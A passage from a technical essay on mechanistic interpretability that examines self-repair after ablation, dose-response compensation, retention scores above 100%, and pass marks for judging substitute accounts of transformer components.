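$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

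where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a correct token with a logit of 15 and a head that contributed 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 for 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% to layer normalisation, although they sometimes describe this as a share of the repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect. They treat the figure as a sign that layer normalisation matters, not as a precise estimate.

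They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it has one: the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values and measured what other directions in the model then contributed. The contribution of direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

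$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the core has its normal value, −1 when it takes its value from the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. Suppose that $\text{own}_r$ is −0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1. The direction then contributes −1.5 normally and −0.5 when the core's signal is gone ($\lambda = 0$). An ablation would count this rise of 1 as repair, but it occurs only because the direction's opposition to the core shrinks in proportion to the core's signal.

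Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach showed the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

The dose scale also shows how a filler can affect a single neuron. Suppose a core neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero moves it past its "false" value on the true statement, a dose of −2, and exaggerates its normal value on the false statement, a dose of +2, so the signal is not removed. The midpoint, 4, would be neutral for this pair. But for another pair with values of 5.1 and 4.9, a filler of 4 is a dose of −10 on the true statement, far outside the range in which the law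 holds.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to layer normalisation. This does not refute the figure of roughly 30%, because removing a head while the model processes ordinary text often shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping a neuron's value for its value on an opposite statement need not. Their evidence comes from one task, and from directions they selected for having weights that write words such as "true" and "wrong". It strongly supports the claim that some compensation is a standing opposition, but does not show that all of it is.

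A retention score depends a good deal on whether repair is proportional to what is missing. Take the head that contributes 0.5 and causes a net loss of 0.2 when removed, and suppose a substitute keeps exactly half of its contribution. If later components always make up 60% of what is missing, the substitute loses 0.25 and regains 0.15. The net loss is 0.10, so head-effect retention is 50%, which correctly matches the half it keeps. If later components respond only when the head is completely gone, the substitute loses the full 0.25 and scores −25%, worse than deleting the head. The straight lines found by Ahmad and colleagues favour the first case, but the variation between tokens found by Rushing and Nanda suggests that neither case will hold everywhere.

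Researchers can limit the problem by measuring only the direct effect, as McDougall and colleagues did for the 76.9%, or by freezing the normalisation factor. They can also look for the compensating components and add them to the account. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how much more their removal matters once the main heads are gone. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete indirect-object circuit roughly halved a measure of incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. The heads it added also did better than matched random ones in all eight other models tested.

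### Scores above 100%

Removing part of a model sometimes improves it. LASER (Sharma et al., 2023) raised accuracy on some tasks by reducing the rank of selected weight matrices. *Thinking Sparks!* reports a similar result for whole heads. Zeroing between five and ten heads that the paper had linked to reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 40.0% to 53.3%, which is a whole-model retention of 133%.

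The reduced model's higher AIME score is no evidence that it works like the original. The score rose from 12 correct answers out of 30 to 16, so the two models must have answered at least four problems differently. A faithful substitute would have made the same mistakes as the original. The change raises the score only because accuracy compares the model's answers with the right answers instead of with the intact model's answers.

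The improvement is also little evidence of what the heads do. Zeroing a group found only in the base model's circuits gave the same 53.3%, and zeroing a group linked to trivia questions gave 50.0%. A difference of four problems could easily be chance, particularly as the model samples its answers at random. On the AMC, an easier competition, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 81.9% to 78.3%.

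Low-rank truncation can raise accuracy for similar reasons, since the discarded directions may contain noise or a learned tendency that causes errors on the test questions. Either finding could help someone improve the model, but a researcher testing an account of the head needs to know whether the outputs match those of the original model. Head-effect retention based on KL divergence can't exceed 100%, because the divergence is never negative.

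### Several accounts that fit equally well

Even a perfect match may fit more than one account of what the network computes. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 could compute "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Substitutes built from these two accounts give the same answer on all four input combinations, so both score 100%.

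The accounts do differ inside the network. When both inputs are 1, the intermediate steps "either" and "both" are true in one account, while both steps of the other are false. A researcher could therefore try to tell the accounts apart by changing intermediate values, as in causal scrubbing and patching.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that causal tests may not single out one explanation of a network. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Different algorithms also passed causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm matched several of the network's subspaces.

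The last result matters for low-rank ablation because finding one set of directions that retains a behaviour does not rule out another. These networks had no attention heads, and their tasks had very few possible inputs. Testing a language model on varied text might leave fewer possible explanations of its behaviour, but a larger network also has more components to combine, which might allow more. Listing all the alternatives is impossible at that size, so a researcher can't tell from a high score how many other explanations would have produced the same score.

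Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One option is to require only that it predict what the model will do or allow researchers to control it. By that standard, two accounts are equally good if they make the same predictions about every planned use. A claim that a head represents subtraction is stronger, because it implies that an equally successful account in other terms is less true.

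### Where to set a pass mark

McDougall and colleagues report that their substitute retains 76.9%, but they don't say what figure would have counted against their account. Shlegeris's 95% was only an informal threshold. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four pass marks before analysing a transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained on sequences of three types of bracket. The description McCann tested was a rewritten version of the trained model's weights, with a role assigned to each part.

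| What the test compares | Pass mark | Reason for the mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | KL divergence below 0.0001 | Doubling the test set should reveal no new disagreements | Missed, at 1.74 times the mark |
| Weights | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 | About one part in 100 of a typical weight | Passed by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of changing one component | Correlation above 0.99 | Would show that the account has each pathway's role right | Passed because of the method of prediction |
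| Predicted and measured losses from removing one component | Correlation above 0.99 | Would show that the account has each component's importance right | Passed because of the method of prediction |

McCann acknowledges that only the first of these tests could have failed. The weights match automatically because the description is the model itself, and a component's predicted effect is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measured one, apart from small numerical errors. The tests were more informative when McCann applied the description to copies of the model trained from other starting points, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

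Fixing the marks in advance prevented McCann from quietly relaxing the one that the description missed. But the marks are not equally well justified. The first two relate to noise and to the size of the weights, while 0.99 is simply a high correlation. None of the four is tied to the smallest error that would matter to someone relying on the description.

Such a link is possible for head-effect retention. Suppose that a head's removal causes an average KL divergence of 0.02, and that one of its behaviours occurs on only one token in 1,000. On those tokens, losing the head causes a divergence of about 0.8, enough to lower the right word's probability from 90% to 30%. Averaged over all tokens, this behaviour contributes 0.0008, or 4% of the head's effect. A substitute that deletes it completely and reproduces everything else exactly scores

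$$1 - \frac{0.0008}{0.02} = 96\%.$$

The substitute would pass a 95% threshold, although it retains nothing on the tokens where the head matters most. If a behaviour has its own inputs and carries a share $s$ of the average effect, a substitute that deletes it can score at most $1 - s$. Ruling out the deletion of a behaviour that carries 4% of the effect therefore requires a score above 96%. A substitute that scores 76.9% could omit a behaviour that carries up to 23.1% of L10H7's direct effect. This rule requires a measure in which errors cannot cancel, such as KL divergence.

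No threshold on the overall score is strict enough to catch the loss of a very rare behaviour. If the behaviour in the example occurred on one token in 100,000, deleting it would lower the score by only 0.04 percentage points, less than most experiments could detect. A researcher who suspects a head has such a behaviour has to collect the inputs that trigger it and score them separately.
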